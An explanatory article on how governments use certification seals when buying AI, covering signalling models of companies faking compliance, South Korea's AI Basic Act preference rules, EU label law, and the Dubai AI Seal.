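# Certification seals for AI companies in government procurement: design, incentives and evidence of effect

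## What a certification seal is and how governments use one when buying

A certification seal is a public mark showing that a body other than the supplier has judged a company, product or process to meet a stated standard. Such marks have long appeared on electrical goods, food and buildings, and in the 2020s some governments began using them when buying artificial intelligence (AI). A public body that wants AI software usually issues a tender, which is an invitation to suppliers to compete for the contract. A supplier with the right seal may be able to enter a tender closed to others or start it with an advantage. Unlike a licence, a seal is voluntary, so a company with no interest in public contracts can keep selling without one.

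### What the buyer cannot see

Suppose an official is buying software that helps decide who qualifies for a housing benefit. The official can compare prices, watch a demonstration and call other customers, but cannot see the data behind the model, which tests the developer ran or skipped, or whether anyone in the company has the authority to stop a release. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows things that affect the product's value and the buyer does not. It also hurts careful suppliers, because testing costs money and a firm that skips it can bid lower and win if buyers cannot tell tested products from untested ones.

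*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) sorts the hidden qualities by how an outsider could discover them. "Credence attributes", such as fairness, can be discovered only through repeated observation or at great cost. Software that gets 6 percent of one group's cases wrong has about a 29 percent chance of handling 20 cases from that group without a mistake, so a single buyer learns little from a demonstration of that size. A body that collects results from thousands of cases can measure the error rate much more reliably. "Potemkin attributes" cannot be discovered from outside, however long one watches. For example, only insiders know whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release or followed its own ethics rules while building it.

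A certifier can vouch for a credence attribute by running a good test enough times, but to vouch for a Potemkin attribute it needs access to the company's records, code and staff. A firm's development practices are Potemkin attributes, so test scores alone are the wrong kind of evidence for certifying them.

In *Market Development* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argued that certification could close gaps in knowledge about AI. Its models were ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient appliances, and LEED, a rating for green buildings. AI is somewhat harder to certify than a refrigerator, because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, and the machine will be the same next year. NTIA named a different obstacle, the difficulty new certification programmes have in gaining legitimacy, and wanted the evaluation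 process to be transparent.

### The parts of a scheme

A certificate can cover a whole company, a management process, a product, or one version of one model. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, covers a process. A buyer learns more about the product on offer from a narrower certificate, but a narrower certificate also goes out of date sooner. If a developer updates its model every month, a certificate for one version is outdated within weeks. A process certificate remains valid after the update, but a well-run process can still produce a bad product. The certificate holder doesn't have to be a supplier. Digital Today reported that South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) gave its AI reliability certificate to the system Gyeonggi Province uses to govern its own use of AI.

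The standard is the set of criteria that the object has to meet. Suppliers can meet every criterion without advancing the scheme's purpose, a failure that Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling. Their example is a rule that requires AI systems to use a certain dataset because it represents the population well. When a better dataset appears, the rule still requires suppliers to use the old one.

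The evidence behind a seal ranges from a completed form to an audit of systems and premises. Weak evidence can lead to what Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling, in which the seal doesn't match what the supplier actually does. One common form is paper compliance, where a supplier produces the documents that the certificate requires and changes nothing else. Drawing on management research, they recommend that qualified independent assessors gather their own evidence and not just read what the applicant submits.

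The certifier grants or refuses the certificate, and may do the assessment itself or leave it to a separate assessor. In accreditation, a recognised authority examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial. A buyer who accepts an accredited certificate therefore relies on the accreditation body to check the certifier and on the certifier to check the supplier, instead of checking either itself.

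The remaining parts are an expiry date, surveillance and withdrawal. The holder must apply again when the certificate expires. Until then, the certifier carries out further checks, known as surveillance, and can withdraw the certificate if one turns out badly. Cihon and colleagues put continuous assessment first among the ways to keep a certificate accurate. It is hard to see how a scheme for AI could do without it, since the certificate would then only describe what was true on the day of the assessment.

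Malta's government launched an unusually complete scheme in summer 2020, with most of these parts. It certified an AI system for one particular use. Applicants described how they developed and maintained the system, who was responsible for it, and how it handled specified failures. In most cases they also had to build in two pieces of software, a "harness" to contain those failures and a "forensic node" to log the system's activity on Maltese soil. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority reviewed the application and an accredited auditor confirmed the result. The government expected demand to come partly from public buyers. When Cihon and colleagues wrote in May 2021, no company had applied.

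Many governments accept a less demanding alternative called an attestation, which is the supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. Official documents sometimes call this a certification too, which obscures the fact that no outsider has checked the claim. Cihon and colleagues, who call it self-certification, judge it the easiest kind of scheme to run but rate it low on how well the mark matches the facts, because the supplier making the statement also benefits from it. Penalties for false statements can improve accuracy, but they apply only after the harm is done, which the paper considers a poor safeguard where the first failure could be catastrophic.

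### Linking the seal to a tender

A seal affects suppliers only to the extent that buyers attach consequences to having it. The strictest approach is to require the seal, so that a supplier without it cannot win a contract. Dubai's government uses its AI seal this way. The rule is simple, but it excludes any good supplier that has not applied for the seal.

A preference leaves the tender open to uncertified suppliers but gives certified ones extra weight. Its effect depends on the size of that weight. Suppose price counts for 70 points out of 100, the cheapest bid gets all 70, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. If two bids are otherwise equal, a certificate worth 5 points lets its holder charge nearly 8 percent more than an uncertified rival and still tie. At 1 point, the margin falls to about 1.5 percent, and few firms would go through an audit for that.

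A government can also check suppliers once, in advance, and let departments buy from the resulting list. In Canada, AI suppliers answer an Invitation to Qualify, and federal departments can then run a shortened procurement among those that pass. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* (2024), which the government was still updating in August 2026, sorts these suppliers into three bands, with maximum contracts of C$1 million, C$4 million and C$37.5 million before tax.

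The Canadian list also has a column for an ethics commitment. A supplier can promise to ask its government clients for the results of their algorithmic impact assessments, which federal departments carry out on automated decision systems, so it can help reduce the risks. The promise is not enforceable, and the government commits not to consider it in any future award. Unsurprisingly, some suppliers have not made the promise. Aviron Industries, a Montreal startup, qualified for the highest band with a "No" in that column, and several others have "No" or "not yet".

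The last link is a contract clause that requires the winner to keep the certificate, or meet the same standard, for the length of the work. The other links all apply before the supplier delivers anything, so they don't cover problems that arise afterwards. Lee Na-yeon (이나연, 2026), in *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야"*, an article for the news site ZDNet Korea, reported a warning to Korean firms focused on getting their papers and entering tenders. The warning was that data and models keep changing after delivery, so the contract should specify who is responsible for updates, maintaining performance and security incidents.

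### South Korea's preference rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act now contains three rules on which AI products public bodies should favour, and two of the rules concern safety. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

Article 30 covers the verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these fields include decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility checks. The housing-benefit software would probably count. Providers of such systems should "endeavour" to get certified in advance, and users should give priority to certified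 systems. But *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, points out that the Act does not require anyone to use certified systems.

Article 35 works the same way for impact assessments, which examine in advance how a high-impact system could affect people's fundamental rights. *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes a soft duty on businesses to attempt the assessment and a firmer duty on the state to favour products that have had one. A business that skips both the certificate and the assessment breaks no rule but loses priority in government purchasing, and the Act sets no points or price margin for that priority.

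The third rule is newer and has a different purpose. Under Article 16(3), which took effect on 21 July 2026 according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy anything for their work. To qualify, a product needs confirmation from an industry association, with technical review by a partner body. They check whether the product uses AI technology, not whether it is safe, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. The Act also frees officials from liability for losses on AI purchases unless they acted with intent or gross negligence, which gives them less reason to examine a product beyond its confirmation.

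That confirmation can still be valuable to a supplier. 42Maru, a Korean AI company, obtained it for two products, LLM42 v.1.1 and RAG42 v.1.3, and gained preferential status in public procurement. The headline of Lee's ZDNet Korea report, *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (이나연, 2026), calls them government-recognised AI products, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for a finding about quality. The confirmation may also become more important. In *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), Shin & Kim told clients to expect it to serve as a core requirement in public procurement, which would make it almost an entry condition rather than a preference.

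Another office, Korea's Public Procurement Service, is developing tender criteria that do relate to quality, covering AI performance, reliability, transparency and risk management, according to *AI-Specific Evaluation Framework for Public Procurement in Korea*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

### Legal limits on labels in the European Union

A government free to favour any seal it likes can use one to exclude foreign suppliers or reward friends, so procurement law restricts how governments use seals. Under Article 43 of the EU's Directive 2014/24, for example, a public buyer may demand a specific label as proof that a product has certain characteristics, but only if the label's requirements relate to the subject of the contract. The requirements must be objectively verifiable and non-discriminatory, and they must have been drawn up in an open procedure in which interested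 groups could take part. The label must be open to any applicant, and the supplier seeking it must have no decisive influence over its requirements. The buyer must also accept labels with equivalent requirements. If a supplier could not get the label in time through no fault of its own, the buyer must accept other suitable proof.

The link to the subject of the contract is the hardest of these conditions for an AI seal to meet. A city buying transcription software can ask for proof of accuracy and data security. It cannot insist on a seal that also covers the supplier's hiring policy, though it may copy the relevant criteria from that seal into its own specification. Seals for whole companies fit this condition poorly. This is a drawback because some of the things a buyer would most like to know, such as who can halt a release, are facts about the company rather than the product.

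These rules are still in force. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* reports that on 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the three main procurement directives. Parliament and Council have yet to agree on it, and ANCE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for ending negotiations. The regulation would start to apply two years after entering into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, which on that timetable means around the end of 2029 at the earliest. By default, quality would count for at least 30 percent of the score, which could leave more room for preferences like those described above.

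### Selection effects and treatment effects

Suppose a government records serious faults in the AI products of 200 suppliers over a year. It finds faults at 9 of the 100 certified suppliers and 21 of the 100 uncertified ones. This difference could have arisen in two quite different ways.

Two different histories could produce a fault rate of 9 percent among certified suppliers and 21 percent among the rest. In the first, certification changed nothing. Of 200 suppliers, half were careful all along, with a fault rate of 5 percent, and half were careless, with a rate of 25 percent. Careful firms found the certificate easier to get, so 80 of them hold it, against 20 of the careless ones. That makes 4 + 5 = 9 faults among the 100 certified firms and 1 + 20 = 21 among the other 100. This is a selection effect: certified firms do better because safer firms were more likely to get certified. In the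 second history, the difference is a treatment effect, because all 200 suppliers started at 21 percent and the work of getting certified brought the holders down to 9 percent.

An official choosing one supplier doesn't need to know which of these histories is true, since the certified firm is the better bet either way. The difference matters to the government as a whole, for example if it makes the certificate an entry condition and all 200 suppliers obtain one. If the effect was treatment, the overall fault rate falls to 9 percent. If it was selection, the rate stays at 15 percent, and the certificate no longer helps anyone tell suppliers apart.

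In the invented case, fault records from before the scheme would be enough to tell selection from treatment. The firms that later got certified would have had 9 faults if the seal had merely picked out better firms, and 21 if certification had improved them. Real cases are harder to judge because firms may make improvements shortly before they apply, and products may be improving everywhere at once. An evaluator needs to track the same firms before and after certification and compare them with similar firms that stayed uncertified over the same years. The comparison is stronger if chance or an administrative accident decided who got certified when, for instance because one region introduced the requirement two years before its neighbour, or because some applicants only just passed and others only just failed. Someone other than the supplier has to count the faults, in the same way for both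 groups.

Evidence of that quality is scarce. Cihon and colleagues base much of their optimism on studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. In those studies, certified firms more often had environmental practices in place, and firms with those practices performed better. Cihon and colleagues take this as a sign that well-designed schemes change behaviour, but selection would explain the correlations just as well, because stronger firms may be more likely to get certified. Some studies cited in their paper give a reason to suspect this, since they found that firms with higher revenues adopt the criteria more substantively because they can afford to.

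## What a supplier gains from a seal, and when faking it pays

What each kind of firm gains by applying determines whether a seal only identifies the safer firms or also makes the others safer. The standard model for working this out comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how a degree can raise a graduate's pay even if the studies taught nothing useful.

### Why the cost of a signal matters

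In Spence's model, an employer cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive worker 1. Education makes nobody more productive, but y units of it cost a productive worker y/2 and an unproductive worker y. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* then raises a worker's wage by 1, which is worth it for a productive worker if y*/2 is less than 1 and not worth it for an unproductive worker if y* is more than 1. So for any y* between 1 and 2, only productive workers reach it, and the employer's guess about who is productive is right.

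If education cost all workers the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a seal separates safe suppliers from unsafe ones only if it is worth more to a safe firm than qualifying costs, and less to an unsafe firm than qualifying costs. A long or tedious process doesn't achieve this, because a 200-page questionnaire takes safe and unsafe firms about the same number of hours. A test on data the supplier has never seen is much better, because a firm whose system doesn't work has to fix it, while a firm whose system already works has little to prepare. Spence also shows that raising y*, the level of education the employer requires, within the range from 1 to 2 doesn't improve the sorting and only costs the productive workers more.

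A useless credential can also persist. Suppose half the workers are productive, all of them get 0.4 units of education, and the employer assumes that anyone without it is unproductive. The employer pays educated workers their average value, 1.5. Anyone who skipped the education would get 1, so everyone gets it, and the employer can't use it to tell which workers are productive. A seal that every supplier holds and none dares to drop would persist for the same reason.

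### A worked example

Suppose a public contract brings its winner a profit of 300,000 (all sums here are invented, in euros). The seal is an entry condition, so uncertified firms win nothing, and a certified firm wins one tender in four. Each tender is therefore worth 75,000 to a certified firm on average. The rest of the example needs six symbols:

- G is the total gain a firm expects from holding the seal, before costs. With one tender, G is 75,000.
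- F is the certifier's fee, 10,000.
- S is what a safe firm spends to qualify, 50,000. It mostly pays for evidence of things the firm already does.
- R is what an unsafe firm would have to spend on real improvement, 400,000.
- P is what an unsafe firm would spend on paper compliance, 20,000.
- q is the chance that the certifier passes a fake, here 0.9.

With one tender on offer, the safe firm applies because it spends 60,000, including the fee, to gain 75,000. The unsafe firm would have to spend 410,000 on improving, which is far more than it would gain. The seal would therefore separate the two firms if faking were impossible. But faking costs the unsafe firm only 30,000, including the fee, and brings in nine-tenths of 75,000, or 67,500. It therefore applies too and makes 37,500, compared with 15,000 for the safe firm.

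A government could make real improvement profitable by putting more business behind the seal, but faking would also become far more profitable. Suppose one certificate now gives access to six tenders, so that G is 450,000. Real improvement is profitable because G exceeds 410,000, while faking brings in an expected 405,000 for the same outlay of 30,000.

| Expected profit after costs | One tender | Six tenders |
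|---|---|---|
| Safe firm qualifies | 15,000 | 390,000 |
| Unsafe firm improves | −335,000 | 40,000 |
| Unsafe firm fakes, 90% chance of passing | 37,500 | 375,000 |
| Unsafe firm fakes, 15% chance of passing | −18,750 | 37,500 |

Improving earns the unsafe firm G − R − F, and faking earns it qG − P − F. The firm pays the fee either way, so F drops out, and improvement beats faking when

(1 − q)G > R − P, which here means (1 − q)G > 380,000.

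The left side is what a faker can expect to lose by failing, and the right side is what it saves by not doing the work. A supplier must also gain more from improving than from staying out, so G must be above 410,000. With six tenders, q has to fall below about 16 percent, which means the certifier must catch at least 84 fakes in 100. The certifier in the example catches 10. At that rate, the government would have to offer 51 tenders to make improving a better choice than faking.

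With only one tender, no certifier could make improvement pay, because the total gain is less than 380,000. A reasonably strict certifier could still keep the unsafe firm out, since faking loses money once q is below 40 percent. So a strict certifier produces a selection effect even when little business depends on the seal, but a treatment effect also requires a lot of business to depend on it.

### What a weak certifier does to the buyer

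Suppose 100 safe firms and 100 unsafe firms apply, and all the safe ones pass, as do 90 of the unsafe ones by faking compliance. The buyer then has 190 certified suppliers, of which 47 percent are unsafe, compared with 50 percent before the scheme existed.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, argues that a safety mark that doesn't reflect a product's actual safety is worse than no mark, because it moves risk onto the buyers least able to see it. In the example, this is true only if buyers check less themselves because of the seal. That seems likely, since seals are largely meant to save buyers from checking. The paper also describes how a product can pass an honest assessment and become unsafe later because attackers have acquired better AI tools, a problem that stricter auditors would not solve.

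The ENERGY STAR label had a high q for years. Manufacturers could certify products by sending the Environmental Protection Agency a list of models that met the requirement (Houde 2022, *Bunching with the Stars*). In 2010, after government auditors found the programme too lenient, the agency introduced independent testing for some technologies and manufacturers. The manufacturers objected to the burden.

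They had a point, because a more thorough assessment raises S as well as lowering q. If a stricter audit added 20,000 to the safe firm's costs in the one-tender case, the firm would spend 80,000 to gain 75,000, so it would not apply. Cihon and colleagues warn that onerous assessments can deter applicants who already meet the criteria. A good assessment is hard to fake but cheap to pass honestly, which is the cost difference in Spence's model.

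### Adding a penalty

Cihon and colleagues also recommend making failure costly to the applicant, through lost reputation or lost business. Let D be the penalty that a faker pays when the certifier catches it. Faking now earns qG − (1 − q)D − P − F, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)(G + D) > 380,000.

If a caught faker also loses access to the next six tenders, that adds 450,000 to D. Improving is then more profitable than faking when q is below about 58 percent, up from 16 percent. The certifier needs to catch 42 fakes in 100, half as many as before. This is a large change for a rule that is easy to write, but it does little when a certifier passes nine fakes in ten, because the faker then has only a one-in-ten chance of being penalized. Its expected profit drops from 375,000 to 330,000, still far above the 40,000 from improving. To deter faking at that pass rate, the penalty would have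 to exceed 3.35 million, which many small software firms could not pay.

Penalties also fall on safe firms that the certifier fails by mistake. Suppose it wrongly fails 5 percent of safe firms and treats them as cheats. With D at 450,000, the expected profit of the safe firm with one tender falls from 15,000 to a loss of 11,250, so it doesn't apply. A penalty should therefore require evidence of deception, not just a failed assessment.

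A scheme with no penalty also lets a faker try again. If each attempt has an independent 15 percent chance of passing, a firm that tries three times has a 39 percent chance of passing at least once. A certifier that seemed strict enough in the six-tender case is then too lenient, unless each repeat is expensive for the firm or a failure stays on record where other certifiers can see it.

Checks after certification can also reduce the gain from faking. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a certifier that measures an AI agent's risk with some error and can require a safety margin to allow for it. If the limit on risk is 10, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and an agent must have a 95 percent chance of measuring below the limit, its true risk can be at most about 6.7. The margin keeps out more unsafe agents, but also some that meet the limit. Some unsafe agents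 still pass, so the paper calls for monitoring, liability and suspension after certification.

Suspension alone is a weak deterrent. If the certifier checks again after three of the six tenders and withdraws the seal from half the fakers, faking still earns 273,750, because a suspended firm keeps the profits it has already made. A rule requiring the firm to repay those profits would deter faking much more.

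### Small firms

A safe firm pays 60,000 to qualify, however small its contracts are. If a small firm bids for contracts with a profit of 100,000, each tender is worth 25,000 to it. If it expects two such tenders while the certificate is valid, G is 50,000. The firm then loses 10,000 if it is safe and qualifies honestly, but makes 15,000 if it is unsafe and fakes.

For any G between about 33,000 and 60,000, honest qualification loses money and faking makes money, so the seal attracts the small suppliers it should keep out, which is worse than simply shutting out small firms. Safe firms could also qualify on paper alone, and the buyer would then have no real evidence about anyone. A milder version of the problem arises in Spence's model if education comes only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit is too little to distinguish the productive workers, and three cost them more than they gain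 from the higher wage. A certificate that has only one level can likewise leave good small firms with no way to show that they are good.

The fee is often a small part of what certification costs a supplier, so subsidising it may not help much. Simcoe and Toffel (2014) report in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* that registering a project for the LEED building rating cost roughly $450 to $600 and certifying it $2,000, while the extra design and documentation came to about $30,000 for a building of median size. Those costs are roughly proportional to floor area. An AI scheme could similarly ask for less evidence when the contract is small and an error would do little harm.

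### Suppliers that sell mostly to private customers

G also depends on how much a firm sells to the government. The commentator Philipp Dubach roughly estimates that government work makes up 53.7 percent of revenue at the data-analysis company Palantir, 5 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Anthropic. A developer that serves all its customers with one model must pay the full cost of improving it, even though the public contracts that reward the improvement are a small part of its sales.

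In a rare case of a government using a contract to try to change how an AI developer does business, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in early 2026 to drop terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The contract was worth $200 million and the company was valued at $380 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic kept its terms. The dispute did not involve a seal, but it would be surprising if the prospect of one influenced such a company more than the loss of an actual contract did.

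But the Pentagon had a stronger threat, and carried it out. It labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which stopped other firms that do business with the department from using its models. The Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that enterprises were pausing projects as a result, though he gave no count. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that government attitudes could affect its commercial customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The label is still in dispute. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to revisit a 2–1 ruling on it (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

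So a government's judgment of a supplier can affect private buyers. But this judgment was negative and legally bound contractors, which makes it weak evidence that a voluntary seal of approval would win a supplier private business.

### No reward for exceeding the threshold

In Spence's model, no worker gets more education than is needed for the higher wage, because more would cost money without raising pay. A seal that a firm either has or lacks creates the same incentive to do no more than the seal requires.

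Houde's study of refrigerators shows how closely firms can follow a threshold. Federal law limits how much electricity a refrigerator may use. To qualify for ENERGY STAR, a model had to use 10 percent less than that limit until 2004, then 15 percent less, and 20 percent less from April 2008. In each period most models just met either the legal limit or the ENERGY STAR requirement, and few went beyond the latter. When the agency running ENERGY STAR announced a tougher requirement, manufacturers brought out qualifying models within the year and dropped the old ones once the requirement took effect.

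The clusters moved with the requirement, so technology alone cannot explain them. Manufacturers could evidently build more efficient refrigerators but mostly waited until the label required them. Houde mentions that they may also have held back improvements to influence the regulator to set an easier requirement. Simcoe and Toffel raise a related worry that a sharp cutoff in procurement rules could lead some suppliers to aim closer to it when they would otherwise have far exceeded it.

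Raising the threshold regularly helps, as the refrigerator example shows. This is harder for AI, which has no measure of safety as simple as kilowatt-hours, and where a requirement set one year may be trivial to meet the next. Having several levels would also help, as in LEED, which has four from certified to platinum, though firms may then cluster at the minimum for each. A buyer that gives preference to certified suppliers could avoid thresholds by awarding points in proportion to a test score, provided the score measures something worth having.

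### Whether public demand spreads to private buyers

The seal's weak incentive for companies that sell mostly to private customers would matter less if those customers came to want the seal too. Governments often hope for this, and Simcoe and Toffel tested whether it happened with green building rules in California. Some cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, and 90 percent of these rules specified LEED. The study excluded cities that also imposed requirements on private developers, so any extra LEED projects by private developers would be a spillover from the municipal rules.

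The data cover 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with a policy were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the others, so comparing the two groups directly would have been nearly useless. Simcoe and Toffel instead matched cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for green tastes. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without one. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which Simcoe and Toffel had not used for matching.

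Each year under a policy was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations, about 30 percent of the average total of 7.4 for the whole period. Neighbouring cities without a policy also gained about 12 percent relative to their own matched group. Because these cities had not chosen the policy, their own governments' enthusiasm for green building is a less likely explanation for the gain.

The result is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow the same cities over time. Cities with a policy gain an estimated 1.1 extra registrations a year for each year since adoption, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate for their neighbours is small but statistically significant. The 30 percent figure therefore depends on comparing different cities, and differences that the matching missed could account for part of it.

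Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and builders who knew LEED, while architects and builders were waiting for clients who wanted it. They found that the effect was no larger in greener cities, although one would expect it to be if the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED. They also estimate that each private registration led about three more local professionals to get accredited, and that having more of these professionals nearby led to more registrations. An AI seal could start a similar process if the obstacle is a shortage of people who know how to test systems and prepare the evidence.

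Other conditions in California were unusually favourable. LEED was new and quickly becoming the dominant standard. Government accounted for about a quarter of spending on maintenance and repair construction, and other studies had found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more rent. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying the result where government buys little and certification brings few direct benefits. The largest AI developers are in roughly that position.

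The study also counted registrations, which declare an intention to certify, and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy. Failing to measure actual improvement would be a serious gap for an AI seal, because private demand also rewards firms that get the seal by faking. If private customers added 30 percent to the value of the seal in the six-tender example, G would be 585,000, and improving would earn the unsafe firm more than faking if q, the chance that faking succeeds, were below about 35 percent. With q at the original 90 percent, the firm would earn 175,000 by improving and 496,500 by faking.

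## The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai AI Seal is a free certificate for companies that do artificial intelligence business in Dubai, United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), a government body, issues the seal, gives each successful applicant a serial number and ranks the company in one of six tiers. The seal covers five kinds of business: consulting, development, infrastructure, integration and ancillary services (Combs, 2025, *Sheikh Hamdan directs creation of Dubai AI Seal for businesses*).

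Dubai's government has told its departments to buy AI services only from companies that hold the Dubai AI Seal, so a company can gain a lot from having it. The seal is free. Its effect on supplier safety depends on what companies must do to qualify, and those requirements have little to do with safety.

### Growth since January 2025

DCAI launched the seal on 20 January 2025 on the instructions of Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed. According to the official launch notice, Dubai Protocol's *Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launches 'AI Seal'* (2025), the seal was meant to give buyers an accessible way to verify AI suppliers, bring those suppliers more business and recognise their importance to Dubai's economy.

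The crown prince met the first holders of the seal at Dubai AI Week in April, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with first batch of companies* (2025). *Beinex one of the first companies to receive the Dubai AI Seal* (2025) reports nine holders. Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* also lists nine, with IBM and the Emirati telecoms group e& in the top tier.

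By then 325 companies had applied. Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal* (2025) originally reported that all of them had received the seal, but corrected this on 22 April after the organisers of AI Week explained that they had only applied. The article also gives a government count of about 800 AI companies in Dubai, so roughly 40 percent of the sector applied within three months. The true share may be lower, because companies that only use AI inside other products can also apply. Malta's scheme had no applicants after most of a year. It is far more demanding than Dubai's, which requires an online form, and this probably explains much of the difference.

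The total was still 325 on 15 May (Varghese, 2025, *UAE goes AI*). In October 2025, Dubai's Department of Finance called on government entities to restrict AI service and consultancy contracts to seal holders (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*).

DCAI continued to grant seals in 2026. The recruitment-software company X0PA AI (2026) announced its seal in January, and *Omnix International recognized as Dubai AI Seal enterprise* (2026) reported another in March. In late October, Nayeem's *Is your Dubai AI business certified?* (2026) was still explaining to companies how to apply. Government demand for AI is substantial, with more than 90 AI applications in use across 20 government entities, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* (2026).

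Dubai does not appear to have published how many companies hold the seal, how many it has refused, or how many have lost it. There is also no public sign of a department facing consequences for buying from a company without one. The refusal rate would be especially useful because it would show whether the seal filters companies or does little more than register them. For example, 150 refusals among DCAI's first 325 applicants would indicate a real filter, while 5 would not.

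### When the seal became compulsory

Accounts have differed from the start on whether government suppliers must hold the seal. Gokulan's report on the launch in Gulf News was headlined *'AI Seal' now mandatory for UAE, Dubai government partnerships*, but four months later Varghese wrote in the same newspaper that the seal was not yet mandatory.

| Date | Source | Wording on government work |
|---|---|---|
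| January 2025 | Dubai Protocol | Partners "must be AI Seal certified" |
| January 2025 | Gokulan | "now mandatory" |
| April 2025 | Dubai Media Office | Companies "must first obtain the Dubai AI Seal" |
| May 2025 | Varghese | "not currently mandatory" |
| August 2025 | Combs | "will be required" |
| October 2025 | Dubai Media Office | Department of Finance "urged" entities to restrict contracts; also "the requirement" |
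| January 2026 | X0PA AI | "increasingly becoming a requirement" |
| October 2026 | Nayeem | "unlocks government contracts" |

Most likely, officials announced an entry condition at the launch but departments had no instruction to apply it until October. Even the October announcement is ambiguous. In it, the Department of Finance first urges entities to use seal holders, then its director general speaks of "requiring" the certificate. At the end, the department tells entities that they must inform AI suppliers of the requirement. The announcement mentions no penalty for ignoring the instruction and no way to request an exemption.

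The legal basis is also weak. The department said its instruction was in line with Article 15 of Law No. 12 of 2020, which reserves government contracts for companies licensed and registered in the UAE and authorised to supply what the government is buying. As the department describes it, the article doesn't require any certificate. It also covers more companies than the seal. A company licensed only in Abu Dhabi could satisfy Article 15 but couldn't apply for the seal, which is open only to companies licensed in Dubai.

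The launch notice extended the rule to "UAE and Dubai government projects", but a Dubai body may not be able to bind the federal government. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *United Arab Emirates* that it was an open question whether federal bodies or the other emirates would recognise the seal.

The uncertainty hardly matters to a supplier in Dubai, because applying is free and it may as well treat the seal as compulsory. It is a bigger problem for a department that wants to buy from a company without a seal and cannot tell whether that would break a rule.

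Some official descriptions instead suggest that holders of the seal get preference. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence promises them "priority access" to future tenders in a summary of the scheme on its website, and Combs reported that they would have a higher chance of winning government AI projects. But if every bidder must hold the seal, it gives none of them an advantage. Departments may be meant to favour the higher tiers, but the October announcement requires only a seal and gives the tiers no weight.

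### How a company applies

The process has three steps, set out in the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025).

1. The company applies online. It can be of any size, but it must operate legally in Dubai and do AI business there. According to Baker McKenzie, the form asks whether the applicant develops machine-learning libraries for other programmers, sells software as an AI product, or uses AI inside something that it doesn't sell as AI. An applicant can give a head office elsewhere, which suits a foreign company with a licensed branch in Dubai.
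2. DCAI staff assess the application using the centre's own classification of AI business activities. The centre told Combs that seals go to companies with "proven and verified activities in Dubai". Its public description of the process doesn't explain how staff verify those activities, for example whether they visit offices, call clients or look at a working product.
3. A successful company receives a seal showing its tier and serial number. It can use the seal in its marketing, and a buyer can look up the number on the centre's website to check that the seal is genuine.

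The centre's description of the seal lists no expiry date, later checks or grounds for withdrawal. A company that lost most of its AI staff a year after applying might therefore keep its seal and its tier. DCAI may have internal rules about this, but a buyer looking up a serial number would not know what they are.

### What the criteria measure

The launch notice says that DCAI judges applicants in six areas, but it lists only four items:

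- the nature of the company's activities and services
- the number of employees who specialise in AI
- current and future projects
- partnerships in the public and private sectors

The total is six if current and future projects count separately and public and private partnerships do too. The October 2025 announcement repeats the list. Middle East AI News adds the maturity of the company's products and research done in the UAE.

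These are mostly measures of how much AI business a company does. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence says the tiers, which run from E at the bottom through D, C, B and A to S, also reflect a company's economic contribution, with S marking the highest impact on Dubai's AI economy. The centre has not said publicly what separates one tier from the next.

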